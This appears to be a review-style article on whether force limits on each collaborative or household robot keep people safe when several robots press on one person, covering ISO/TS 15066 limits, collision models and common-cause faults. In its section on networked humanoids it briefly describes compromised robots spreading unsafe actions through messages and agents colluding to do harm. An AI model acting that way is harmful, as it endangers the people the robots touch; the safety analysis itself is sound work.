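# The combined force of several force-limited robots acting together

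## How a robot's contact force is limited, and how several robots can act on one person

Power and force limiting caps the force, pressure and energy that a robot can deliver to a person's body, to make contact between them acceptable. Engineers developed it for factories, where robots had long worked behind fences and lighter machines now work within arm's reach of people. A force-limited robot is one whose own contact force is capped, by its design or by a safety function.

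Most engineering work on limiting contact force deals with one robot touching one person. Two or more robots that act on the same person or object at the same time form a group, whether or not anyone coordinates them. Robots that share an operator, a control service or a software supply form a fleet, and members of a fleet become a group only when they act on the same person or object at the same time. Whether caps on each robot still limit the harm a group can do depends partly on mechanics and partly on what engineers test. Both depend on what the cap on a single robot actually restricts.

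### Capping force and detecting contact

The main documents, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are ISO 10218-2, on installations with industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. They describe four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. A person may guide the robot by hand, the robot may stand still while somebody is near, or it may slow down and keep its distance. The fourth method, power and force limiting, is for robots that may bump into somebody while moving.

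DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published a practical guide to the method, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). It divides the protective measures into passive and active ones. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers are passive and work without electronics. The active measures are safety functions that monitor torque or force, speed, and position. Position is monitored so that the arm cannot reach a worker's head or neck.

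A robot can register contact through a touch-sensitive skin, through a force sensor, or through torque sensors in its joints. In the last case, a push of force F on the arm adds a torque to each joint equal to JᵀF, where J is the matrix that relates joint movement to movement at the point of contact. The controller works out what torque the planned motion should need, compares it with the measured torque, and treats the difference as contact. If the difference passes a threshold, the robot makes a protective stop. The spreadsheet that accompanies DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) offers detection thresholds from 0 to 100 N, with 50 N as the default. (A newton, N, is about the weight of a 100-gram object, so 50 N is roughly the weight of 5 kg.)

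Because a robot keeps moving during its reaction time, the guide normally requires speed monitoring as well as force monitoring. It also requires enough redundancy that a single fault does not disable the safety function. When integrators, who combine robots and other equipment into a working installation, measure contact forces, they may not rely on any software limit that is not a safety function. DGUV warns that many installations exceed the contact limits needlessly because someone set the safety parameters incorrectly.

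Each contact must stay within separate caps on force and pressure. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the pressure cap matters most for edges on tools and workpieces, while the force cap usually governs broad contact with an arm or a padded surface. A soft, wide pad can press hard without hurting the skin. According to DGUV, force still needs a cap in that case because deeper tissue can take too much load and because the push must not knock the person over. Being knocked over is a motion of the whole body, so it depends on every push the body receives.

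### Pressing and striking

The force limits depend on whether contact is quasi-static or transient. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressing, as when a machine traps a hand. Transient contact is a brief impact after which the person can move away. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compared quasi-static contact to clamping and transient contact to a bump or knock. ISO/TS 15066 sets the boundary between them at half a second and, for most of the body, accepts twice as much force in transient contact as in quasi-static contact.

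The type of contact depends on whether the person is free to move, as well as on duration. *From Head to Toe*, a set of slides from the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), sorts contacts by speed and by this freedom to move. Slow contact is a push if the person is free and clamping if the person is constrained. Fast contact is a free impact if the person is free and a clamping impact if the person is constrained. The slides list clamping impacts at high robot speed as forbidden because of the high risk of injury. Clamping here means trapping a body part between a robot and something that does not yield, usually a table or a fixture. It can also be another robot, and then the type of contact changes although neither robot has changed its own speed or force.

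Inspectors test both bumps in free space and clamping with a force gauge on a spring whose stiffness imitates that of the body part. They take the highest reading for a bump and the sustained force for clamping, where they also check that any initial spike stays below the transient limit.

### Where the limits come from

A body-region limit is the highest force or pressure that the standards allow on a given part of the body. The table gives the force limits for five regions and two properties of the body used in the collision model below. DGUV and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) give the same quasi-static force values.

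| Body region | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Transient force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |

The limit for the face does not increase for brief contact, and the DGUV guide tells integrators to rule out contact with the head wherever the layout permits.

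These limits come from two sources, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held each subject still with vacuum mattresses and pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 mm on a side, against one of 29 points on the body. They increased the force by 2 to 5 N per second until the subject pushed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. Thresholds varied widely between subjects. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median was 58 N and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 35 and 102 N, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises. The project summary describes the thresholds as a safe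 limit for healthy people but cautions against applying them to people who are ill.

The standard-setters then set the limit at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, where about three in four subjects had reported the start of pain.

The force limits in the table rest on less evidence. According to the notes in the DGUV guide, they come from a review of 180 published sources by the insurers' research institute and are meant to stay below even minor injury. An earlier version appeared in the insurers' 2009 recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the values were carried from there into ISO/TS 15066. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call this part of the table preliminary and set out to replace it with measurements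 on 112 people. For slow pressing with a blunt, padded disc, they propose 80 N at the breastbone and 60 N at the abdominal muscle, compared with 140 N and 110 N in the standard. For the back of the hand they propose 150 N, slightly more than the present limit. The official force limits for the trunk are therefore roughly twice the force at which pain begins in their data, but still well below the level of injury, since bruising takes about three times the force that starts pain.

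ISO has not yet adopted these figures. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 incorporated the old limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review from the University of Twente (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

Zanella and colleagues reason that if pressure is what hurts, doubling the contact area should double the permissible force. A small experiment suggests otherwise. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, by Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), describes pressing three sizes of plunger against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at a mean of 20 N with a 7 mm square, 64 N with the 14 mm square used in the Mainz study, and only 32 N with a 24 mm square. The Mainz size gave the highest thresholds of the three. An experiment with 11 men and a hand-cranked device is not enough to overturn a standard, but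 the result makes it risky to assume that people tolerate more force when it is spread over a larger area.

Each of these experiments used a single plunger or pendulum to load one point, so they provide little evidence about what a person tolerates when several points are loaded at once.

### The collision model

The standard converts a force limit into a speed limit using a model with two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_H, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents the tissue. Both are effective masses, meaning the mass that the robot or the body part presents at the point and in the direction of contact. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg because it swings away easily, while the chest has one of 40 kg because much of the body moves with it.

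The derivation, which Zanella and colleagues set out in full, runs as follows.

1. The spring is shortest at the instant when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. The kinetic energy before contact is ½ m_R v². At the instant of greatest compression it is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*². The difference is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair.
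3. That difference is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/2k.
4. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F²/2k, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed: v_max = F_max / √(μk).

If a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg strikes a chest, the reduced mass is 5 × 40 / 45, or 4.44 kg. With a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and the transient limit of 280 N, the speed limit is 280 / √(4.44 × 25,000), or 0.84 metres per second. At that speed the chest wall compresses by about 11 mm and stores 1.6 joules. Five kilograms is realistic for a light arm. Zanella and colleagues give the Franka Emika Panda, a common research robot, an effective mass of 5.5 kg with nothing attached.

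In this example from the same model, the force passes a 50 N detection threshold about 2 milliseconds after contact and peaks at about 21 milliseconds. The robot has less than 20 milliseconds to detect the contact and brake before the peak, so the force of the first impact depends mainly on the arm's speed when it hits. Contact detection matters more after the impact, when it stops the robot from continuing to press.

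Carrying a load also lowers a robot's speed limit. The standard's rule of thumb for effective mass is half the robot's moving mass plus the full mass of its load. If the same robot holds an 8 kg object, its speed limit for contact with the chest falls from 0.84 to 0.57 metres per second.

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) criticise the standard for assuming a fully inelastic collision, one without any rebound, because real bodies do rebound. Zanella and colleagues reply that the limit does not depend on this assumption, since the force peaks before any rebound begins. Their more serious criticism is that the standard lowers the permitted force for a clamped body part but leaves its effective mass unchanged, as though the part could still recoil. A part that cannot move behaves like an infinitely heavy one,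 so μ equals the robot's own mass. Correcting for this lowers the quasi-static speed limit for the 5 kg robot only slightly at the chest, from 0.42 to 0.40 metres per second, but at the hand the limit falls from 0.70 to 0.23. A support, meaning whatever holds a person in place against a push, can therefore cut the safe speed to about a third, and a second robot can act as that support.

This model represents one robot making one contact. Its reviewers call for richer models that can represent several contacts at once. They also call for methods to assess sustained contact, such as guiding a person or carrying something together, where a collision formula is of little use.

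### Four ways for a group to act

When several robots touch one body, the vector sum of their contact forces is the net force, which moves the body. The parts of those forces that cancel in the sum make up the squeeze force, which compresses the body. Most of what a group of robots can do to a person falls into four arrangements, which differ in which of these forces grows.

Several robots may push a person against a support from the same side. Suppose two robots each press with 100 N on the chest of a person whose back is against a wall. The wall pushes back with 200 N, so the trunk is compressed with a force of 200 N, although neither robot exceeds 100 N. Without the wall, the 200 N would be a net force, and the person would stumble or step back.

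If two robots push on a person from opposite sides, each with 100 N along the same line, the net force is zero. They squeeze the body with 100 N, not 200 N, just as one robot pushing with 100 N would squeeze it against a wall. The person could have backed away from one robot alone, but now each robot holds the person against the other, so the person is clamped.

In the third arrangement, the robots hold a person at several points, for instance one at each wrist. Every grip may stay far below the limit for its body region, but the person can no longer recoil freely. The higher limits for transient contact are based on the assumption that the person can.

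Several robots may share one load, such as a wardrobe, a mattress, or a person they are lifting out of bed. A robot's payload cap is the greatest load that its rating or settings allow it to carry. Two robots with caps of 25 kg can in principle hold close to 50 kg together. If the shared load strikes or falls on somebody, the effective mass depends on the load itself and on how firmly both robots grip it.

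### Household humanoids and fleets today

The robots that might form such groups in a home are few and new. The best documented is NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, which opened pre-orders in October 2025. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report of November 2026, describes it as 168 cm tall and weighing 30 kg, with a soft body in a knitted suit instead of a hard shell. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists the manufacturer's figures of 25 kg for carrying capacity, 8 kg for payload per arm and 70 kg for maximum lift. According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), tendons drive its hands, which have tactile sensing and force control.

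NEO is unusually light. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg, based on data for more than 160 humanoid models. All but two makers, 1X and Clone, cover their machines in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in mid-2026, the two-legged 4NE1 from the German company Neura Robotics weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), and some models are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg). At that weight a fall may be a greater danger than a push, and limiting the force of the arms does not make a fall less dangerous.

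In the collision model, a rigid 30 kg body would have to move slower than about 0.43 metres per second to stay within the transient limit at the chest. NEO's stated walking speed is 1.4 metres per second. This comparison overstates the force NEO would exert, because its padding softens the contact and its joints can give way so that only part of its mass takes part in a collision. Still, it shows that a walking robot can exceed a force limit with its body even when its arms stay within it. The limits also come from industrial work with healthy adults, whereas a home may contain small children and frail old people. The DGUV guide excludes household robots.

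These machines still do little without help. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the Californian company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 and plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can book a session in which a company employee steers it remotely with a virtual-reality headset. These sessions provide data for the AI model that all NEOs run on, so in that sense the robots form a fleet from the day they ship, even though each is alone in its own house.

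Factories are further along in using humanoids, but they mostly keep people at a distance. Mint reports that humanoids from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts plant. In BMW's ten-month pilot in South Carolina, Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, and the carmaker put up additional barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News. Neither account describes two humanoids handling the same object or touching the same person. The evidence on groups therefore has to come largely from mechanics, tests on single robots and research on other kinds of machine.

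## The case that limits on each robot are enough

There is no established defence of the claim that limits on each robot also protect people from several robots at once. Making the case requires combining what standard-setters and robot makers argue about single robots with some steps that follow from the logic of the standards.

The argument is that pressing and bumping cause harm where the robot touches, so a limit at each contact protects each place touched. The limits are low enough that going somewhat over them causes pain but not injury. A person with room to move steps away, and the stricter limit for clamping already covers a person who has no room. Light robots cannot push very hard, and robots that work independently seldom press on someone at the same moment.

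### A limit at each contact

The first of these steps comes from *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (BGIA, 2009), an early version of the force limits published by the research institute of Germany's accident insurers. BGIA derived the values by analogy with existing limits for closing edges, such as those on powered doors. The force limit applies to the total external force on the collision area and is meant, together with the pressure limit, to keep the strain on one body part tolerable. BGIA allowed injuries no worse than category 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the mildest grade, and ruled out bleeding wounds and fractures.

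BGIA wrote about one robot and one worker, but its reasoning extends easily to several robots. Suppose one robot presses a forearm with 100 N while another presses the opposite shoulder with 100 N. The forearm tissue carries 100 N whether or not the second robot is there, and both contacts are within their limits. A third robot touching the thigh would not change the force at either contact.

This step works as long as the contacts are far apart and the harm stays near the surface. If two robots each press on the same patch of chest with 100 N, the total is 200 N, which exceeds the 140 N limit. BGIA's wording arguably forbids this, since it caps the total force on the area. But a robot that senses only its own 100 N would not stop, because that force is below the limit. The step also doesn't cover effects on the whole body, such as a fall.

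### The margin between pain and injury

Even if forces do add up, a defender can argue that the limits are well below the level that causes real injury. In Control Design's report, Nelson Shea of Universal Robots called the values conservative. Zanella and colleagues explain that pain begins before even mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. They add that there is very little accurate data on mild injury, because most estimates come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

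The best-known figure for the margin is the factor of three between the onset of pain and bruising, reported by Behrens and colleagues. They call the findings initial and know of only one pilot study that examined the onset of injury in more than one subject. Their own tests give some reassurance, since they caused no injury in about 29,000 observations on 112 people, and no subject noticed any added tenderness afterwards.

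However, the factor of three is measured from the onset of pain, and the official force limits for the trunk are already well above that. At the breastbone, three times the 80 N that Behrens and colleagues propose is 240 N, or 1.7 times the official limit of 140 N. At the pectoral muscle, three times their proposed 60 N is 180 N, or 1.3 times the limit. At the shoulder joint, the estimate is also 180 N, which is below the official limit of 210 N. For brief impacts on the breastbone, the estimate is 330 N and the limit is 280 N. These estimates are rough because they all rely on a single ratio, but they suggest that one robot at the official limit already uses up much of the margin.

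Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested the margin more directly in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*. They pressed a soft, wide probe slowly against 29 points on the bodies of 40 healthy men in their twenties. Each man signalled when the pressure began to hurt and again when he could bear no more. The table shows the forces at which three in four men had given each signal. The last column is the bearable maximum divided by the ISO limit.

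| Point on the body | Pain begins (N) | ISO quasi-static limit (N) | Most the men could bear (N) | Bearable maximum ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 50 | 140 | 246 | 1.8 |
| Pectoral muscle | 33 | 140 | 160 | 1.1 |
| Abdominal muscle | 37 | 110 | 149 | 1.4 |
| Shoulder joint | 45 | 210 | 255 | 1.2 |
| Lower back | 91 | 210 | 394 | 1.9 |
| Pelvic bone | 67 | 180 | 178 | 1.0 |
| Pad of the forefinger | 139 | 140 | 510 | 3.6 |
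| Shin | 94 | 130 | 384 | 3.0 |

At 28 of the 29 points, the ISO limit was higher than the force at which three in four men had reported pain. Describing the force limits as pain thresholds is therefore misleading, at least for these men and this probe. The evidence on injury supports the standard better. Although every man continued to the highest force he could bear, very few had even minor bruises, and a specialist found that nobody needed hospital treatment. Most still felt some soreness at the breastbone and the base of the neck a day or two later, but only when someone pressed there.

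If two robots, each at its limit, pressed on the same part of the chest, the total force would be 280 N. That exceeds what three in four of these men could bear at the breastbone or the pectoral muscle, and is somewhat above the rough estimate for bruising. A finger or a shin could take a doubling much more easily. A defender of per-robot limits can reply that BGIA's ceiling always allowed for a bruise. DGUV likewise explains that, depending on the risk, the permitted strain may be based on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise. This reply is fair for two robots and a healthy adult, but it means abandoning the claim that contact will not hurt, and it gets weaker with each robot added.

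The limits for brief impacts used to be stricter. In 2009 BGIA allowed 210 N at the chest and 250 N at the back and shoulders, while the present limits are 280 N and 420 N. Behrens and colleagues found that people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in slow pressing, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 times across the body. ISO sets the limit for brief contact at twice the limit for slow pressing, which is thus about right on average but too generous for some parts of the body.

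All these figures come from healthy adults. BGIA allowed its limits to be used only if a company doctor confirmed that each worker was fit for the task and signs were posted to keep everyone else out. Nobody screens household members this way.

### A person who can step away

The argument relies heavily on the person being free to move. According to DGUV, inspectors who test a bump in free space need not expect sustained clamping, because the person dodges. BGIA required enough room around the workplace for the person to dodge.

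Most experiments fasten the body part in place, which makes them harsher than a collision with somebody who is free to move. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes thresholds from such experiments as a worst case that may overstate the injury from free contact, and calls for structured studies of free collisions. Han, Park and colleagues took a step towards such studies in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), using a pendulum to strike the unfastened upper arms and thighs of 37 healthy men aged 19 to 32. The speed rose from 0.8 metres per second in steps of 0.1 until the subject reported pain or the speed reached 2 metres per second. The skin reddened in two cases, both on the thigh with a wedge-shaped striker, and nobody had a bruise.

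Defenders of per-robot limits can also argue that when a group pushes from one side, a person who is free to move does not have to resist the combined force. A larger net force moves the person sooner instead of compressing their chest against something.

But that motion has to end safely. The pendulum experiment cannot show whether a free person would stay upright, because the men hit on the thigh held a support to keep from falling. The argument also assumes that the person is alert, steady on their feet and has somewhere to go. One robot leaves most directions open, but several robots around a bed or in a narrow kitchen may block them all.

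### A second robot in place of a wall

If the person does step back into another robot, defenders of per-robot limits can answer that the quasi-static limit already covers being pinned against a wall, and that a padded robot with flexible joints gives way more than a wall does. If the first robot may press a hand against a steel table with 140 N, it is hard to see why pressing it against a second robot with the same force should be worse.

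Zanella and colleagues provide the strongest support for this view, although they discuss only single robots. They show that if engineers set a robot's speed by assuming that the body part cannot recoil, the peak force stays below the threshold however freely the person can move. A robot with this speed limit would stay below the threshold whether the person had a wall, a sofa or a stationary robot behind them.

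Trapping is also the hazard that safety bodies know best. *Prevention in the field of collaborative robotics* (Belingard and Salvage, 2018), a survey for the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, cites studies that found crushing, directly or against a rigid object, to be the main cause of robot accidents. Most of those accidents involved conventional industrial machines. DGUV requires some means for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. When two robots trap somebody, releasing either one may be enough, whereas only the robot can be released when somebody is trapped against a wall.

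This case depends on whether anyone applied the clamping limit where the robots touch the person. DGUV wants integrators to lay out a workplace so that any clamping that can happen affects only the arms and hands. Where the layout rules out clamping of the trunk, the integrator can work to the higher limit for a brief bump. A fixed wall appears in the drawings, but a second mobile robot can put a solid surface where the assessor assumed open space. The person is then clamped by a robot whose settings suit a bump.

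### Light robots and chance timing

Makers of household robots such as NEO rely heavily on low weight and soft construction for safety. The collision model supports this approach for single contacts, because a robot with a lower effective mass can safely move faster. Belingard and Salvage note that robots designed to work beside people move more slowly and carry less than conventional ones, which prevents some accidents. But they caution that such robots are not necessarily safe by design.

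A light mobile robot has a further advantage because it will slip or topple before it can push very hard. This assumes that the robot is not bracing against furniture and that the group is small, because three 30 kg robots together weigh as much as one 90 kg robot.

The last step, about timing, is an inference, because the people who set the limits did not discuss it. If contacts are brief and the robots are independent, their contacts should rarely overlap. Suppose two robots each touch a person once an hour, at random, for half a second. Their contacts overlap only when they begin within half a second of each other, which would happen about once in 3,600 hours of shared work. Five robots form ten pairs, so contacts from some pair would overlap about once in 360 hours. If each contact lasts ten seconds, contacts from even two robots would overlap about once in 180 hours.

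Much therefore depends on how quickly a robot stops pressing. In BGIA's worked example, a robot fits parts into a console while a worker holds cables out of its way, with hands and arms as close as 8 cm. The controller compares the measured force with the force expected at each point of the task. It treats a difference of more than 8 N as a collision and reverses the robot's arm at once. To stay under the 180 N impact limit that then applied to the hand, the arm must reverse before it has compressed the tissue by 2.4 mm. A robot that retreats like this is unlikely still to be pressing when another arrives, whereas one that merely stops in place may go on pressing until someone moves it.

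Contacts in quick succession seem less of a worry than simultaneous ones. Behrens and colleagues left only about five seconds between impacts on the same spot. They cite earlier studies with no clear evidence that such repetition changes a person's pain threshold.

The weak point in the timing argument is its assumption that contacts by different robots are independent. Two robots carrying a wardrobe touch it together by design. Every robot in the room may come to help a person who falls, and one software fault can affect a whole fleet at once. In such cases the contacts overlap because they have a common cause, so multiplying their small probabilities underestimates the risk.

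### The British review of the draft limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded an early outside review of the limits, published in 2012 while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft. The review, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, examined the evidence for the force limits, the methods for testing them, and whether the approach was likely to protect people adequately. It also covered equipment failures and human behaviour. Its conclusions do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

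Robinson (2023), a safety engineer at the testing company TÜV SÜD, summarises the criticisms in *Be on guard for cobot safety*. The reviewers found that the specification gave little weight to psychological, behavioural and organisational influences on the risk of collision, or to the speed at which people move. They also pointed out that the criteria for an acceptable collision took no account of how often injuries happen. Two of these points bear directly on the case for limits on each robot, although Robinson does not present them as objections about groups.

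The force of an impact depends on the person's speed as well as the robot's, so a person who dodges one robot can hit another harder. The robot in the earlier example has an effective mass of 5 kg and a speed limit of 0.84 metres per second for contact with the chest. If a person turns away from another machine and steps towards this robot at 0.5 metres per second, the closing speed is 1.34 metres per second. The same collision model then gives a peak force of about 450 N instead of 280 N, although the robot has kept to its speed limit.

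A limit on each contact also doesn't limit how often contacts happen. If each of five robots bumps into a worker once an hour, the worker is bumped 40 times in an eight-hour shift, and all of those bumps can be within the limits.

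## The case that a group of robots needs limits of its own

If a limit lets each robot press with a force F, then n robots pressing in the same direction can deliver n × F. The limit doesn't restrict the number of robots, so their combined force has no ceiling. Five robots capped at 100 N each can press on a person's chest with 500 N, more than three times the 140 N limit for slow pressing, though each robot alone stays within that limit.

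House wiring has a similar problem. Each appliance has a rated current, but a household can still plug too many appliances into one circuit, so electricians fit a breaker that cuts off the circuit when the total current gets too high. Force limits on each robot provide no such cutoff for the robots' combined force.

Only a few robots can fit around one person, and fewer can reach the same side of the chest. This limits their combined force, but the limit depends on the size of the robots and the room, and it may be far above what a person can bear. If a family with two robots buys a third, the possible total rises by half even if no robot's settings change.

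Makers could respond by lowering the force cap on each robot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that exchange information over a network, describes a controller that lets a humanoid hug people and help them stand up, with force thresholds adjustable from 5 to 15 N. At 15 N each, it would take ten robots to exceed the chest limit, so the lack of a limit on combined force hardly matters for contact this gentle. It matters more for robots that lift somebody out of bed, because they have to press much harder.

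### Limits that depend on the surroundings

Zanella and colleagues call safety an emergent characteristic that depends on the environment, the task and what people do, as well as on the robot. They report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 reflects this, since engineers can now validate only applications as collaborative, no longer robots by themselves. They are writing about single robots, but by the same reasoning a second robot is part of the first one's environment.

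In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification it criticises, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that the specification defines quasi-static contact in two ways. It first defines it as contact with a body part that cannot move away, but later adds that the force must last for an extended time. If a robot traps a hand against a table and retreats at once, the contact meets the first definition but not the second.

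Assessors can therefore treat the same contact differently. In the earlier example, a robot could approach an immovable hand at only about a third of the speed allowed for a hand that can recoil. If a second robot's position determines whether the hand can recoil, the right speed for the first robot depends on that position. An integrator can avoid the problem by always assuming that the hand cannot recoil, but the robot then works much more slowly.

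According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard already sets the effective mass of the thigh at 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg is not free to recoil. It makes no similar adjustment for an arm that another robot is holding.

The experiments behind the limits also loaded only one point at a time. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes limits from such experiments as reference bounds for the conditions of the test, and those conditions did not include pressing on the chest and the abdomen together. The experiments therefore do not show whether two contacts that are far apart hurt no more than either one alone, or whether together they make it harder to breathe.

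### Robots that press at the same moment

The case for limiting each robot separately relies partly on the fact that independent robots seldom press on someone at the same moment. Suppose each of three robots presses on a person on 1% of occasions. If they act independently, all three press together on one in a million occasions (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one faulty command makes all three press, which engineers call a common-cause failure, they press together every time the fault occurs.

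Even a rare shared fault changes the result. Suppose a fault affecting all the robots causes one in a hundred of each robot's presses, while the rest are independent. The shared fault then occurs on one in 10,000 occasions. The table compares the two cases, assuming the robots all press in the same direction with 100 N each.

| Robots | All press at once, if independent | All press at once, with the shared fault | Total force (N) |
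|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10,000 | 500 |

When robots fail independently, the largest combined forces are by far the rarest. The shared fault removes that protection, because going from three robots to five adds 200 N to the largest total and barely changes how often it occurs.

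Driverless taxis show that such faults happen in working fleets. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 cars run by the internet company Baidu stopped one evening because of what police called a system malfunction. Waymo, an American operator, recalled 3,791 vehicles in April 2026 after one failed to stop at a flooded stretch of road, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

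Identical robots can cause trouble together even when none of them is faulty. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated junctions with dead traffic lights as four-way stops. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, explains that this works in isolated cases but led to gridlock at the scale of the outage. The parallel with force limits is close, because a rule that was reasonable for one car had a bad result when many cars followed it.

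The argument about common causes applies where several robots already surround one person, for instance in a care home. A faulty update to shared software could make thousands of household robots press too hard, each on a different person. That would be a serious failure of the limits on each robot, but the forces would not add up. Making a fleet safe is a different aim from limiting the combined force of a group. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, presents a humanoid maker's aim as fleet-wide, but 500 robots could each be safe alone and still press too hard on someone when acting together.

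### What a network adds to the risk

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "per-robot safety floor" for the protections that still work when a humanoid loses its network connection. These include onboard balance control, bounded interaction forces, software filters that block unsafe movements, and ways of falling that limit the damage. In their account, networking leaves these protections unchanged but adds three risks that one robot cannot manage alone.

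One risk in a group of robots is staleness, when information arrives too late to reflect the current situation. If two robots are helping somebody to stand and one stumbles, the other may keep lifting according to a plan that no longer applies. Another is correlation, when several robots depend on the same communication or coordination process. If they all transmit at once, for example, the shared information can become out of date for all of them. The last is propagation, when an error or an attack spreads from one robot to others. An attacker can corrupt a model that the fleet shares. In teams controlled by language models, one compromised robot can pass on unsafe actions through its messages.

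Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networked humanoids need containment in addition to the protection on each robot. Robots should check how old information is before using it for control, and every function that depends on the network should have a local fallback. Operators should verify shared knowledge before sending it to the whole fleet and be able to trace where commitments and human approvals came from.

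There is little experimental evidence on how large these risks are. Only two of the studies in the survey report humanoids falling because of communication delays, and both used simulated robots. None measured interaction forces while the network was impaired. The survey recommends that future tests of physically coupled robots report peak forces as well as falls.

### The gap in safety reviews

Nguyen and colleagues include bounded force in each robot's safety floor, but their discussion of safety does not cover what happens when several robots' bounded forces add up on one person. The risks they attribute to the network concern information.

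A much larger review, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It draws on more than 500 papers about AI systems that act in the physical world. Its section on collaboration begins with the observation that new risks emerge when several agents share a physical space, then covers infection, in which one compromised agent spreads harmful behaviour to others, and collusion, in which agents coordinate to do harm. Its section on human interaction covers handing over objects and the manipulation of trust. Neither section discusses combined contact force.

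Li and colleagues mention force limits as one of several mechanical fail-safes that protect people independently of the AI. This is a strength for a single robot, because an attacker who takes over its software still cannot exceed a limit built into its hardware. But an attacker who takes over five robots can make each one press on the same person with force up to its limit.

Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 under four headings: physical safety, cybersecurity, standards, and ethics. It has no separate heading for contact with several robots, but it finds that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

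This gap is only weak evidence that people have overlooked a serious danger, because reviews summarise existing research and few humanoids yet work within reach of people, let alone in groups. Still, a manufacturer cannot cite these reviews as evidence that limits on each robot are enough.

Some of the tools for closing the gap already exist. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, lists excessive force, outdated estimates of the robot's state and service failures among the hazards to analyse. It recommends recording, for each hazard, who or what could be harmed, what triggers the hazard, which signals reveal it and how severe it could be. If an assessor starts the record from the person instead of the robot, it should include the forces from every robot that can reach that person.

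### A cap on the total or an assessment of the installation

The arguments for group limits lead to two different remedies. One is to cap the total force the robots may apply to a person while they work. The other is to assess the whole installation before work begins, instead of assessing each robot separately.

A cap on the total force might use the safety margin that Pagliarani and colleagues define as ρ = 1 − F/F_max, where F is the resultant contact force and F_max is the force allowed in that situation. A negative margin means the force exceeds the limit. They wrote the formula for one robot, but it extends to several if F includes all their contacts. With a limit of 140 N, a robot pressing with 100 N has a margin of 0.29. Two such robots pressing in the same direction have a joint margin of −0.43, although each robot's individual margin is still positive.

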